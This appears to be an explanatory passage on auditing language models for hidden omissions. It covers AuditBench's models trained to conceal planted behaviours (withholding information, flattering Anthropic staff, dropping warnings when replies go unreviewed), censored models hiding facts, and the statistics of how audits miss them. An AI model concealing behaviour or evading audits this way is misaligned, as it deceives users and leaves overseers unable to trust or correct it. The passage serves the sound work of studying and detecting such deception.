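For Tulu-3, the crawler's 30 topics include all 28 found by direct questioning, so the estimated total is 30 × 28 / 28, or 30. This would mean the crawler missed nothing, but the true total is 36. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, also gives 30.

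Two independent lists of these lengths would share about 23 of the 36 topics, and the formula would then give roughly the right total. If the lists were independent, the chance that all 28 topics would be among the crawler's 30 is about 1 in 70,000. The overlap is so large because both methods rely on the model to name what it avoids and have difficulty detecting refusals that depend on the form of a request. An auditor without the published data would see only the perfect overlap, which looks like evidence that the methods worked.

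Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease registers. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, positive dependence between two sources leads to an underestimate. Assessing that dependence requires at least one more source, so the review recommends using three or more.

An extra source helps most if it misses different things. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken on a test system that separately recorded the true number. Two activity logs passed through components that failed at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. With these logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which didn't depend on those components, raised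 this to 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for faults in the data.)

Even an estimate from three sources can be wrong with no sign of error. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. When this extra loss reached a fifth, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before.

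For refusals, an independent source could be a set of test requests that people write without consulting the model. Suppose these requests reveal 24 of Tulu-3's 36 topics: 20 of the 30 the crawler found and four of the six it missed. The estimated total is then 30 × 24 / 20, or 36. The auditor should merge the crawler's list with the one from direct questioning before comparing them with the test requests. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* similarly combined two closely linked official sources of death records before comparing them with church records.

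False entries instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that if one list is complete, the formula gives the true total divided by the other list's precision (the share of its entries that are correct). If the crawler had listed 40 topics and only 30 were real, comparing its list with the complete list of 36 would give an estimate of 48.

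### Fourteen planted behaviours

Tulu-3 refuses openly, and nobody trained it to deny its refusals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides harder targets, which are copies of Llama 3.3 70B that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour is to withhold information when users might harm animals. Another is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, leaving out criticism. Most of the other behaviours add something to an answer, such as flattery or invented citations.

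The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training against confession, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right, so the success rate measures how often an audit finds the behaviour but doesn't account for wrong guesses.

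| What the agent had in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three sampling tools, with a second model writing many varied inputs | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| The same three sampling tools, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

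The best tool raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. The three sampling tools did not help until a second model supplied the inputs, partly because the agent used the tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of these tools, the agent never used it.

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It fell to 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. An audit's detection rate therefore depends heavily on which models with planted behaviours it was tested on.

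Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. When it also had results from the ready-made conversations, it succeeded in only 37. Those conversations mostly covered other dangers, such as sabotage, and the agent tended to follow up on their results instead of exploring for itself.

The agent rarely found the missing criticism by conversation alone. With one of the sampling tools, it found the omission in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool produced examples of users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. Questions about meat or pest control probably come up in any broad audit, but few auditors would think of posing as Anthropic staff.

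### A drop from 20% to 19%

An omission that depends on a trigger is also hard to detect by counting. Suppose a model normally mentions a term in 20% of its answers but never mentions it on the 5% of prompts that contain the trigger. Its overall mention rate falls only from 20% to 19%.

To detect this drop, an auditor could compare the model with a reference model that mentions the term 20% of the time on all prompts. The number of answers needed depends on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For a power of 80% and the usual 5% threshold, the number of answers from each model is approximately

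*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.20 and *p*₂ = 0.19, this is about 24,600.

On the affected prompts alone, 14 answers are enough to detect the omission, because a model that mentions the term at the normal rate of 20% would leave it out of all 14 only 4.4% of the time. This calculation assumes the auditor knows the normal rate exactly, which makes detection easier. Even with that advantage, detecting the drop in the full set of prompts would take about 12,400 answers.

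| Share of prompts affected | Overall mention rate | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 16% | 1,450 |
| 5% | 19% | 24,600 |
| 1% | 19.8% | 626,000 |

If the share of affected prompts falls to a fifth of its earlier value, detection requires about 25 times as many answers. These figures assume that the answers are independent, and more would be needed if answers to the same prompt were similar.

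An auditor who can roughly guess the trigger can avoid most of this work. If the auditor sorts the prompts into 20 equal groups by subject, and one group contains exactly the affected prompts, testing all 20 groups requires a Bonferroni correction. This raises the number of answers needed per group from 14 to 27, for a total of 540. But if the trigger is unrelated to the subject, every group will have a mention rate of about 19%, and sorting the prompts will not help.

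In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to leave out warnings about clear dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the reply before the user saw it. They trained a control model on the same user messages to always give the warnings. They then tried ten existing methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers per method from each model. The two models omitted warnings at indistinguishable rates.

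If none of an auditor's prompts implies that replies go unreviewed, none of the answers will be affected, and collecting more of them won't reveal the omission. The control model is important here too, because some of the methods could draw out the bad behaviour from either model. An auditor who hadn't tested the control might have mistaken this for a detection.

Kane and colleagues propose guessing the omission instead of the trigger. They briefly trained a model with a hidden omission and a control model on 450 examples of answers that openly leave out warnings, allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. The model with the hidden omission learned to leave out warnings faster than the control. They found the same pattern for four other planted behaviours. If too many parameters can change, both models learn the behaviour easily and the difference disappears, and if too few can change,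 neither learns it.

The method was weaker on the other planted behaviour that mainly involves omission, stopping partway through a list of tasks. Models struggled to learn this behaviour when only 5% of the parameters could change, and so did the model that already had it. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

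### Measuring how much an audit misses

An auditor can measure their miss rate directly by examining models with planted omissions. Someone else trains several copies of a model, each to leave out a different term on a certain kind of prompt, and trains matching controls on the same prompts with the term left in. The auditor then examines all the models without knowing which is which. The miss rate is the share of planted omissions the auditor fails to find, and the false-alarm rate is the share of controls the auditor wrongly flags.

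Before the audit, the person who planted the omissions has to check that they work. Kane and colleagues screened a set of smaller AuditBench models in this way and used only seven whose planted behaviour was clear enough. Planting a behaviour can also have side effects. Some early AuditBench models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's next message because of an error in the training data. An auditor could have recognised from this that the models had been altered, without finding the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found the fault in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data and retrained the models.

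Many planted omissions are needed to show that an audit's miss rate is low. If an audit finds all 14 planted omissions, the exact version of the rule of three puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 19%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the audit would have to find 59 out of 59. Repeating the audit on the same few models, as in the 64 runs on animal welfare, provides little evidence about other kinds of omissions.

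An auditor who knows the miss rate can calculate how likely a model is to be hiding an omission when the audit finds none. The table assumes that the probability of a hidden omission was 20% before the audit and that the audit never raises a false alarm. It uses miss rates from AuditBench.

| Case | Miss rate | Chance of an omission after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, ordinary conversation | 6% | 1.5% |
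| All behaviours, best tool | 42% | 9.5% |
| Hardest models, average tool | 78% | 16% |

In the last case, the audit barely changes the auditor's opinion. The calculation also assumes that real omissions are as hard to find as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted omissions may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave recognisable traces in its internal activity.

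An auditor who can't train models can still test part of the method by deleting a term from a known share of the collected answers before analysing them. This test shows whether the counts would reveal an omission of that size and helps measure the judging model's errors. It doesn't show whether the prompts would have triggered a real omission, which is often the harder part of detection.

### Concealment that nobody planted

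Chinese developers have released models with omissions that no researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses two Qwen3 models and several larger ones to distinguish concealed knowledge from a lack of knowledge. Mention rates alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

The testbed's 90 questions cover 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. To find out what a full answer would contain, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions accurately. They kept what appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and had another model check it, which left more than 1,500 facts.

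A judging model then read ten answers to each question from every model tested. For each fact, it recorded whether an answer stated the fact, contradicted it or did neither. A fact that none of the ten answers states or contradicts is a silent omission, unless the tested model refused to answer the question.

The researchers then looked for ways to make the models more forthcoming without teaching them anything about the 12 subjects. One was to train them further on honest answers to unrelated questions, and another was to show a model its own truthful answers on other subjects. Neither method can supply a fact the model hasn't learned, but either may lead it to state a fact it was concealing.

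| Model and condition | Facts stated | Facts contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, normal | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, normal | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shown truthful examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, normal | 26.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, shown truthful examples | 92.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |

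Chance explains few of the missing facts. A single answer from GPT-4.1 mini contains only 82% of the facts, but ten answers together contain nearly all of them. A single answer from Qwen3-32B contains 45% on average. If every fact had a 45% chance of appearing in each answer, only about 0.3% would be missing from all ten, but 9% were neither stated nor contradicted in any of them.

The smaller Qwen3 model stated 47 percentage points more of the facts after honesty training, so ignorance is a poor explanation for much of what it normally fails to state. But most of its failures were contradictions rather than omissions. DeepSeek-R1 is more useful for studying omissions because it omitted nearly half of the facts. After seeing the truthful examples, it failed to state only 8% of them. At least 41% of all the facts must therefore have gone from omitted to correctly stated.

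Guessing may account for some of the gain. After honesty training, 37% of the smaller Qwen3 model's answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 45%. An auditor could test for guessing by asking about invented events or adding plausible but false claims to the list. If the model also makes more of these false claims after training, part of its apparent knowledge is guesswork.

A knowledge check can confirm that a model knows a fact, but a model that fails the check may still know it. DeepSeek-R1 may never have learned the 4.4% of facts still absent from its answers, or the examples may have been too weak to bring them out. With Qwen3-VL-8B, truthful examples raised the share of facts stated to only 50%, so an auditor who had tried no other method would have mistaken many concealed facts for gaps in the model's knowledge.

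The way the researchers selected questions favoured those that elicit falsehoods over those that elicit omissions. They started with 960 questions and kept the ones that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The judge that scored accuracy was instructed not to treat omissions as errors, so a true answer that left out the main event could get full marks. Questions that Qwen3-32B usually answered this way were therefore unlikely to be included in the testbed.
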